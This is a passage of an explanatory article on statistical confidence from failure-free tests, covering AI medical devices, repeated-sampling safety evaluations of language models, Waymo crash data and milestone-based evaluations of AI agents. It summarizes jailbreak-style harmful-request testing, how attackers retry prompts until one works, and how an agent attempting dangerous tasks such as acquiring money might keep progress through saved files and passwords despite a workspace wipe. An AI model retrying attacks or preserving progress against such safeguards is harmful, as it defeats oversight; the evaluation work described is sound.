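A company can also meet its performance goals at a setting that hospitals may not use. The maker of cmTriage compared the software with radiologists at a setting with 86.9 percent sensitivity and 88.5 percent specificity. At its default setting, the software catches 93 percent of cancers, but its specificity is only 76.3 percent, well below the 82.6 percent goal. The lower specificity may be sensible for triage, since a false flag only changes the order in which a radiologist reads the scans.

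### Several images, few clinics

The special controls for retinal software also require companies that use several samples from one patient not to assume the samples are independent without good reason. IDx's repeatability study shows why. Operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras, and for 23 of them the software gave the same result every time.

Suppose a company photographs 20 diseased patients ten times each, and the software is always right about 18 of them and always wrong about the other two. Counting photographs gives 180 successes out of 200 and a lower bound of 85 percent. Counting patients gives 18 out of 20 and a lower bound of 68 percent. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

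n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of results, m is the number in each group, and ρ is how strongly results in the same group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In this example ρ is 1, so 200 photographs are worth 20.

The repeatability study has the same problem if someone reads its 99.6 percent agreement as a result from 235 independent trials. One of the 24 patients got inconsistent answers, so at 95 percent confidence the true share of such patients could be as high as 18 percent.

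Patients from the same clinic can also resemble one another, because they share a camera operator and a neighborhood. IDx-DR's 198 diseased patients came from ten clinics, or about 20 each. If ρ were only 0.05, they would provide as much information as about 102 independent patients, and the lower bound for sensitivity would fall from about 82 to 79 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference between clinics, but with so few diseased patients in each, they could have detected only large differences. The loss of information is greater when the same number of patients come from fewer sites. Innolitics lists a triage device for collapsed lungs whose 949 test X-rays came from four hospital networks.

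### Enriched samples and small groups

Diseases are often rare, so companies add extra cases to their test samples, which statisticians call enrichment. The cmTriage test set contained 400 cancers among 1,255 mammograms. At the real-world rate of about 0.5 percent, finding 400 cancers would take about 80,000 mammograms.

Enrichment leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged if the added patients are typical, but it greatly raises the chance that a flagged patient is ill. At cmTriage's default setting, about 65 percent of the mammograms it flagged in the test set would show cancer, compared with about 2 percent of those it flagged in ordinary screening.

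The added patients may also not be typical. Halfway through the IDx-DR trial, researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, and 101 of the 198 diseased patients came from this group. Abràmoff and colleagues corrected specificity for this but planned no correction for sensitivity. The software flagged 97 percent of sight-threatening cases and 85 percent of the others, so its measured sensitivity rises when more of the diseased patients have sight-threatening disease. If half of them had been sight-threatening cases instead of a fifth, sensitivity would have been about 91 percent.

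Healthy cases can also be unusually easy. The normal mammograms in the cmTriage set were ones that radiologists had rated negative or benign, with two years of follow-up. That choice probably left out many mammograms that looked suspicious at first but turned out to be harmless, and those are likely to be hard for software as well.

A bound for all patients is also weak evidence of how well the software works in a small group. Detailed scans found swelling at the center of the retina in 19 of the IDx-DR patients. The software flagged 16 of them, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity of 60 to 97 percent. Only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian. If a quarter of them had the disease, as in the whole sample, the lower bound would be 29 percent even if the software caught all three cases.

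Black participants made up 47 percent of the patients without usable results but 28 percent of the patients analyzed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race between the two groups, but by a simple comparison of those shares, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 100.

For machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images, FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) now requires test data separate from the training data, with enough cases from each important group to calculate a confidence interval for that group. Software that is 90 percent sensitive needs 100 diseased patients per group to have a 70 percent chance of meeting an 80 percent sensitivity goal, so testing four groups takes 400.

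### Changing the software after clearance

A trial supports only the version of the AI software that researchers tested, but companies want to keep improving their software. A predetermined change control plan lets a company describe future changes in advance, along with how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

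Suppose a plan lets a company release any update that flags at least 89 of 100 new diseased patients. An update whose sensitivity has fallen to 80 percent would pass about 1.3 percent of the time. If the company tried ten such updates, the chance of at least one passing would be about 12 percent, so a plan should limit or count the attempts.

Companies may also reuse data from earlier trials. In 2022 the maker of IDx-DR, by then called Digital Diagnostics, won clearance for version 2.3 by running it on images from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives its sensitivity as 87.7 percent, with a lower bound of 82.2 percent. Reuse is efficient and allows a direct comparison between versions, but the bound is valid only if engineers did not use those patients' results to adjust the software. Stored images cannot show how the software performs with a new camera, so the company ran a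 new trial for a handheld-camera version at eight clinics in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that trial.

### Checking performance in ordinary use

Software can also perform worse without changing, if clinics buy different cameras or start seeing different patients. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life (Morrison Foerster, 2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA's expectations include testing on representative populations and monitoring after sale for drift, a gradual change in performance. The guidance is still a draft. The FDA listed its completion as a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, then made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

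Monitoring a device in use is harder than running a trial, because clinics rarely learn whether its results were correct. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 patients whom the software cleared had the disease. The researchers knew this only because experts had graded everyone. In ordinary use those 25 people would go home, and the clinic might not discover the mistakes for years, if at all.

A company can track the share of patients its software flags, which was 29 percent in the trial, but a drop could mean either healthier patients or more missed cases. Experts could tell which by grading a random sample of the patients the software cleared. In a sample of 300, they would expect to find about 13 missed cases at the trial's rate and 26 if the rate had doubled.

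In October 2025 a manufacturer petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI, including triage software, from 510(k) premarket review under certain conditions, according to comments by the American College of Radiology.

The FDA is considering a similar trade for generative AI, whose answers can vary even when the question stays the same. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the paper also suggests testing these devices on benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear that the paper sets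 no requirements. Monitoring can make up for the added uncertainty only if someone notices the device's mistakes, and missed diagnoses are especially easy to overlook.

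## Language models: what counts as an independent trial

Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, a tester can collect a thousand answers from ten questions. If no answer is a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent when each answer counts as a trial and 26 percent when each question does.

### Where chance enters

A language model is one program, like the software in an infusion pump, but chance enters through both its inputs, as in the reactor analysis, and its output. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking it at random according to the probabilities it gives each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At zero, it should always pick the most likely one.

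A tester who repeats one prompt samples only the model's random choices, while a tester who sends many different prompts also samples what people might ask. The table shows the main ways to count independent trials.

| Unit of trial | What varies between trials | What a clean run supports a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The model's random choices | One prompt, worded exactly that way |
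| Prompt | The request, and the random choices | The kind of requests the prompts came from |
| Version of a prompt template | The names and numbers filled into a fixed text | That template |
| Conversation | Everything the user and model write until it ends | Whole conversations of that kind |
| User | People's habits and needs | The share of users who will meet a failure |
| Model version | How the developer trained and set up the model | The developer's process |

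The trials in the last row are the most expensive. If a developer's last ten versions all turned out to be safe, that would support only 74 percent reliability, at 95 percent confidence, for the process that made them.

A failure rate for one unit, such as a response, does not convert easily into a rate for another, such as a user. Suppose a model fails in 1 response out of 10,000 and each user gets 20 responses a day. If failures occurred at random, about half of all users would see one within a year. If they came mostly from one kind of request that few users make, a few users would see many failures and most would see none.

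### Ten prompts, a thousand responses

Suppose a tester sends a model ten dangerous requests, 100 times each, and the model refuses every time. Responses to the same prompt tend to agree, as repeated photographs of one patient's eye do, so the same correction applies. If there are m responses per prompt and the correlation between them is r, N total responses count as N / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent trials. If r is 0.5, the tester's 1,000 responses count as 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20 independent trials. With no failures in 20 trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 14 percent.

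At that correlation, no prompt can count for more than two trials, however often the tester repeats it, because m / (1 + (m − 1) × r) never exceeds 1/r. Repetition still helps a little when prompts are hard to write. A 95/95 claim takes 59 different prompts sent once each, or 36 sent five times each. Sending each prompt 100 times only reduces the number to 30.

The tester can't estimate r from a clean run, because a run with no failures doesn't show how failures cluster, so the value has to come from earlier tests in which the model sometimes failed. The formula is also only a rough guide for clean runs, since it describes the precision of an average. In this example, the bound is about 15 percent if most prompts never fail and the rest fail often, but about 6 percent if failure rates vary more smoothly between prompts, following a beta distribution.

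The tester can avoid guessing r by counting each prompt as one trial that succeeds only if all 100 responses are clean. Ten successes give the 26 percent bound, whatever the correlation.

### What repeating a prompt reveals

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows how strongly failures can cluster. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and collected 25 responses to each. They ran the test with and without a basic safety prompt.

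| | After 5 responses per prompt | After 25 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt: failed responses | 93 of 1,565 (5.9%) | 485 of 7,825 (6.2%) |
| No safety prompt: prompts with any failure | 36 of 313 | 57 of 313 |
| Safety prompt: failed responses | 10 of 1,565 (0.6%) | 46 of 7,825 (0.6%) |
| Safety prompt: prompts with any failure | 4 of 313 | 6 of 313 |

Collecting five times as many responses hardly changed the failure rate per response, but without the safety prompt it revealed 21 more prompts that could produce a failure. Five responses without a failure are weak evidence about a single prompt, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent.

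If every response had the same independent 6.2 percent chance of failing, about 250 of the 313 prompts would have failed at least once in 25 responses. Only 57 did, and those failed 8.5 times on average. These counts imply a correlation of at least 0.27 between responses to the same prompt, so the 7,825 responses give no more information about the average failure rate than roughly 1,050 independent ones would.

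The researchers also tried to predict which of the 277 prompts that were clean after five responses would fail later. The 28 prompts they ranked most likely to fail included 3 of the 21 that did, and a random choice of 28 would have included about 2.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) is named after the accelerated tests that engineers use on electronics. Broadwater sends the same prompts many times and raises the sampling temperature as a form of stress. In a calibration run, about 5.5 percent of responses from Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, failed at temperature zero, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0.

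Raising the temperature is only loosely comparable to accelerated testing, which needs a stress that makes failures more common. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest made failures only 1.4 times as common. In the main study, which covered four models, GPT-OSS 20B failed less often at higher temperatures, on about 8 percent of responses at zero and 3 percent at 0.8. Most of its failures at zero were incoherent text, not harmful advice.

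The main study used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons, with 100 responses to each at temperature zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a companion paper, gives the number of prompts as about 225. The difference matters because the number of prompts largely determines the precision of the results. Broadwater treats responses as independent trials and calls this an approximation, but calculates error bars for the temperature comparison by resampling whole prompts, which allows for clustering by prompt.

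Broadwater mainly argues that testing each prompt only a few times hides risk. With three responses per prompt at temperature zero, GPT-OSS and Gemma scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, 7.8 and 19.5 percent of their responses were failures. But the number of responses per prompt doesn't change the expected average score. Under the same scoring rules, the 100-response results come to about 0.92 and 0.88. Chance can't explain drops that large, so something else probably differed between the two runs. More responses per prompt do show how many prompts fail occasionally, and in all four models the share of prompts with no failures was lower with more responses.

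The comparison between the two models also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted, eleven times as often when answers without a clear refusal also counted, and 2.5 times as often when incoherent text counted too.

### Measuring failures rarer than 1 in 1,000

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried to measure much rarer failures. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent takes around 10 million random trials. Kim and colleagues turned nine grade-school math problems into templates with variable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each.

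Failures were concentrated on a few values. In one template, the task is to work out how many of a juggler's balls are blue, and a fraction with 31 possible values gives the share of the golf or tennis balls that are blue. About 82 percent of GPT-OSS 20B's failures on this template came when that fraction was 2/7. If all 31 fractions were equally common, the model's failure rate with 2/7 was about 137 times its rate with the others. A tester who filled in the template once, with a different fraction, and repeated that prompt a thousand times would probably have missed these failures.

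Kim and colleagues used the pattern to reduce the number of trials, with a method called importance sampling. A tester draws the failure-prone inputs more often than they would normally occur and gives each failure on them less weight. Suppose 2/7 appears in 1 problem out of 31, and the tester draws it half the time. Each failure on 2/7 then counts as (1/31) / (1/2), or about 0.065 of a failure, and the weighted average still estimates the ordinary failure rate. In the best case, the method cut the number of trials needed 156-fold. On the other templates the reduction was less than 18-fold, and sometimes there was none.

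The method can concentrate on failures only after it has found some. If early samples contain none, it keeps sampling evenly from all inputs, so it can't shorten a test that a model passes without a failure.

Each trial in this study also combined several responses to a problem. The researchers took the most common answer and checked whether it was right. On one template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 0.87 percent of the time with four responses per trial and 0.095 percent with sixteen, but neither figure is the failure rate for a user who asks once.

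Kim and colleagues found no failures in 10 of the 27 combinations of model and template when they took a vote among at least eight answers. From a million draws, they calculate an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million, using a 99 percent interval. But they drew repeatedly from about 100,000 problems with stored answers. Counting each problem once gives a limit of about 53 per million.

Both limits apply only to versions of that one template. Qwen2.5-Math, with its answer chosen by a vote among sixteen attempts, failed on 7.2 percent of the versions of a problem about dice and on none of the versions of a problem about putting eggs or olives on trays. For a claim about grade-school math in general, testing the nine templates is closer to running nine trials than 900,000.

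### What 604 clean cases show

LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, applied the success-run formula directly. They had language models turn written descriptions of systems into SysMLv2, a formal language engineers use to describe designs. A checking program listed the errors in each file, and the model revised the file until no errors remained. All 604 cases ended with an error-free file, which gives a success rate of "at least 99.51%" at 95 percent confidence, calculated as 0.05^(1/604).

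The 604 cases are 151 descriptions, each given to four models. If some descriptions are hard for every model, the effective sample size is less than 604. Counting each description once gives a lower bound of 98.0 percent, which is also the bound for each model separately. LaVoie and colleagues limit their claim to descriptions like those in their benchmark and to the mixture of the four models they tested, so an engineer who uses only one of the models can't rely on the 99.51 percent bound.

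Each trial was a whole cycle of checking and repair that ended only when the file passed. On the first attempt, 51 percent of files passed, ranging from 39 percent for the weakest model to 83 percent for the strongest. After two repairs, 94 percent had passed, and the slowest file took seven repairs. This differs from Barr's retesting because the models changed the file each time, and an error-free file loads in the engineering tool. But the bound applies to a user willing to wait for as many repairs as it takes. It also covers only whether the tool accepts the file, and LaVoie and colleagues did not check whether the designs were correct.

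Some safety results give a percentage without the number of trials. Kim and colleagues quote an OpenAI figure that GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations 99.9441 percent of the time on internal safety benchmarks. One failure in 1,789 trials would give that percentage, and so would 559 failures in a million, but the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.27 percent in the first case and 0.06 percent in the second. A reader needs the number of trials to tell these cases apart, and the number of different prompts to judge whether the trials were independent.

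### Whose requests the prompts represent

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a trial as one task in a fresh session, so that nothing from an earlier task can affect a later one. A task may take several related prompts. The paper's method, HIP-LLM, divides tasks into areas such as coding and reasoning, and each area into narrower types. It assumes that success rates within an area are related, so results on one type of task also shift the estimates for the others in that area. It weights each type by how often people use the model for it. It also repeats the Bayesian calculation for a range of priors and reports the range of answers.

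The weights given to different kinds of questions can matter more than the statistics. GPT-4o answered 91 percent of yes-or-no reading questions correctly and 55 percent of high-school reading questions. It would succeed about 87 percent of the time for a user who asked 90 percent yes-or-no questions and 10 percent high-school questions, and about 59 percent for a user with the opposite mix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90 and 84 percent, the same mixes give about 89 and 85 percent.

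Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true reliability was 58.6 percent. When they weighted task types by test-set size instead of actual use, all four statistical methods they compared estimated it at about 57 percent. Testing more tasks in the same proportions would not remove that error.

HIP-LLM also estimates the chance that a model will complete several future tasks in a row without a failure, which may mean more to a user than a rate per task. A model that is exactly 95 percent reliable has slightly less than an even chance of completing 14 independent tasks without a failure.

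Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argues that a reliability claim should name the users it covers. In his example of a customer-support chatbot, a trial is a whole conversation about a billing dispute, including any handover to a person. The company accepts the chatbot only if the 95 percent upper bound on the serious-failure rate is below 2.5 percent. His illustrative estimate of the rate is 1.8 percent, but the upper bound is 2.9 percent, so the chatbot does not qualify. About 12 failures in 667 conversations would produce those figures. At the same observed rate, the company would need roughly 1,400 conversations in total to bring the bound below 2.5 percent.

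Even a representative list of requests may leave out the different ways people word them. Zhao cites a study in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Repeating one wording 100 times would not reveal this variation.

A bound on a language model's failure rate, like any other bound, depends on test conditions that match use. Broadwater projects about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma, but that assumes every query resembles the study's risky prompts. If only 1 in 1,000 did, those prompts would cause about 20 failures. The bound also depends on accurate grading. Broadwater used another language model as the grader and checked 100 of its 72,620 judgments by hand. Even if all 100 were correct, the grader's error rate could still be 3 percent. Attackers also choose the prompts that work and can keep trying. If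 a prompt gets a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time, someone who sends it 299 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one.

### What an update does to the count

The version that a bound covers includes the model and, according to Zhao, the instructions the company adds to each conversation, the settings for choosing words, the documents the model can look up, and the filters on its answers. In the test of 313 harmful requests, adding a safety prompt cut the failure rate from 6.2 to 0.6 percent without changing the model. Failure-free results with that prompt would therefore be weak evidence that a product without it is reliable.

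The count of clean trials restarts at zero after each update, as it does after a change to a syringe's design, so frequent updates make it hard to accumulate trials. Suppose a company changes its chatbot every week and tests each version on 59 new prompts without a failure. After a year it has 3,068 clean trials, which put the average failure rate of the year's 52 versions below 0.1 percent. But the current version has passed only 59 trials, so its own failure rate could be as high as 5 percent.

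## Driverless cars and AI agents: clean records and rare harm

Driverless cars also have to restart their count of clean trials after a software update, and their worst failures are far rarer than a chatbot's. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

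### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the success-run formula and treated each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, a rate of 0.0000000109 per mile. At 95 percent confidence, the number of miles needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million

The rule of three gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Using half-mile trials instead of one-mile trials would not change the distance, because each trial would carry half the risk and the fleet would need twice as many.

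Like the 59-unit test, this one fails many good products. A car as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car with half the human death rate would have a 22 percent chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles a test that allows deaths would need. For a car with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate, an 80 percent chance of showing the improvement would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety".

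The confidence level matters less. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for vehicle components, but even that level would require 64 million miles.

The calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues objected that any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in the car beforehand. The researcher preferred to ask how much the miles add to that confidence. Suppose a company is 90 percent sure before road testing that its car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Under the least favorable prior consistent with that belief, 76 million miles without a death would make the company 95 percent sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. A company that starts out 50 percent sure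 would need 300 million miles.

### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven almost the 275 million miles that RAND's calculation requires. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. The company still does not compare deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small to show a statistically significant difference. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

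The company compares injury rates instead. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes rather than 1,023, or 82 percent fewer. Its cars had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have had about 58.

Injury crashes are common enough that a car's rate can be tested quickly. No more than two injury crashes in 1.7 million miles would show, at 95 percent confidence, that a car's rate was below the human rate of 3.77 per million miles. A car with Waymo's record would pass this test about 90 percent of the time. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) chose which outcomes to study partly because their 56.7 million miles were enough to test them.

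Using injuries as a guide to deaths assumes that whatever prevents one also prevents the other. This is plausible here, since the reduction is even larger for serious crashes, and a driverless car has no driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone. But the assumption would fail for a rare fault that sometimes killed people and hardly ever caused minor injuries.

The comparison also depends on estimating the human crash rate fairly. Waymo adjusts that rate for where its cars drive within each city and for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

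Outside researchers found a similar advantage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an insurer-funded research institute, found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The study also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). There is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars operate.

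### Old versions and new roads

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them, arguing that splitting them would make the results less precise, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers routinely pool data on other vehicle safety technology. It approves each new release through a separate process.

Pooled data can show whether the service has reduced injuries so far. Applying the result to today's car requires assuming that the newest version is no worse than the average of the earlier ones. If the newest version had driven 10 million miles with twice as many injury crashes per mile, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. If the company looked at the new version alone, it would see about 13 injury crashes where it expected 7, and would probably notice. It could not detect a doubling of serious crashes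 this way, because the expected number would rise only from about 0.1 to 0.2.

The crash comparison also covers only surface streets, because the company had driven few miles on freeways. It began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

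Freeway trips resumed from July 29, but the problem came back. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that cars had repeatedly entered active work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. The company then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). The California restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

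This is consistent with the injury figures. Freeway construction zones were outside the test distribution, so city miles could not show how the cars would handle them. Crash counts would also have missed the problem on any road, because a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anything counts as a success.

A better trial for this fault would be an encounter with a freeway construction zone. Showing at 95 percent confidence that a car mishandles at most 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 encounters without a mistake.

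### Testing AI agents one milestone at a time

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. Developers test whether agents could complete dangerous tasks, such as acquiring money or setting up computers of their own. In these tests, a clean trial is one in which the agent fails.

Complete successes are rare, so testers can run a whole task many times and learn little. Forty tries without a success would show, at 97.5 percent confidence, only that the agent succeeds less than 8.8 percent of the time. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues introduced a way to learn more from the same number of runs. They divided a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, set up the situation at the start of each, and ran the agent from there ten times.

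Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyzed one of these tests. The task had four milestones, and two early Google models failed all ten unaided runs at each. To calculate a bound, they looked for the success rates that would make the whole task most likely while still giving forty failures in a row at least a 2.5 percent chance. The worst case is an equal rate p at every milestone, with

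(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p = 8.8 percent

The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty runs of the complete task could support a bound no lower than 8.8 percent, so dividing the task makes the bound more than a thousand times lower.

### What a failed attempt costs

An agent in use can keep trying after it fails, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts it could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 in 100. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

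If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In 169 attempts, such a streak could start at any of the first 166. Each possible streak has at most a 1 in 16,600 chance, so the chance of at least one streak is at most 166 / 16,600, or 1 percent.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. Ten attempts contain 210 sets of four, but adding up their probabilities overstates the risk because the sets overlap. The exact chance of at least four successes is 0.8 percent for ten attempts and 1.2 percent for eleven. The table also includes a case in between, calculated with the same counting method.

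| What the agent loses when it fails | Attempts allowed for a risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway through | 20 |
| Only that attempt | 10 |

The 185 figure is higher because the simple count includes some streaks that cannot happen. If an agent passes the first milestone and fails the second, it has used two attempts, and no full streak could have started at either. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer to check every combination of success rates compatible with the test results, and the risk stayed below 1 percent for 185 attempts.

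The difference between 169 and 10 is large in practice. An agent that passes each milestone 8.8 percent of the time is almost certain to finish within 169 attempts if it keeps its progress, but has less than a 1 percent chance if it starts over after each failure. Certifying 169 attempts for this agent would take about 190 clean runs at each milestone instead of 10.

Agents that work on computers can often save files, passwords and notes, so a tester who doesn't know what a failure erases should probably assume that the agent keeps its progress after one. As a safeguard, the developer could wipe the agent's workspace after every failure. By the same calculation, if the agent has no other way to save its progress, the same test results would then support many more attempts.

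### When test results understate the risk

These figures all assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use is never higher than its success rate in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it.

The milestone method could fail if the prepared starting points are harder than the situations an agent creates for itself, or if the agent learns from its failures. It could also fail if success at different milestones depends on the same thing. Suppose an agent has an 8.8 percent chance of hitting on a good plan at the start of a task, and passes every milestone if it does and none if it doesn't. In separate test runs it would pass each milestone 8.8 percent of the time, and multiplying those rates would give a 1 in 16,600 chance of finishing the whole task. Its real chance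 would be 8.8 percent, the same limit that forty runs of the complete task would have supported. The milestone method is therefore more informative than complete runs only if success at one milestone does not make success at the next much more likely.

The model also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. This is hard to guarantee for a capable agent, since testers may not think of every way to complete the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. The best check is to run some complete tasks as well, although a small number of runs can reveal only large errors.

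### Small rates and large numbers

A bound that looks small for one trial can allow many failures once people use a product widely. After 59 clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 4.95 percent. If a chatbot with that record answers a million requests, the bound allows an average of up to 49,500 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test doesn't show that.

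| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.95% | 49,500 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 10 |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

By the rule of three, a product that passes n trials without a failure could still have up to about three expected failures in its next n uses. If it is used a thousand times as often as it was tested, the upper bound is about 3,000 expected failures. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

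Expected harm also depends on how serious the failures are. If 1 chatbot failure in 1,000 injured someone, 49,500 failures would cause about 50 injuries. That many failures might be tolerable if each were only a wrong restaurant recommendation.

Kalra and Paddock estimate that Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. Driverless cars that passed the 275-million-mile test could still have a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If they did all of that driving at that rate, about 32,700 people would die each year. That is roughly the number who died on American roads in 2013, so the test would show only that the cars were no worse than the drivers they replaced.

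Dangerous tasks done by AI agents have no comparable human death rate to measure against, and even one completed task might be unacceptable. The 1 percent limit in the milestone example applies to one series of attempts. If 1,000 people each had an agent make the permitted number of attempts, the limit would allow an average of up to ten completions. Keeping the expected number below one would require a limit of less than 1 in 1,000 for each person. With the same forty clean runs, each person's agent could make only 19 attempts if every failure erased all progress, and 6 if the agent kept its progress.
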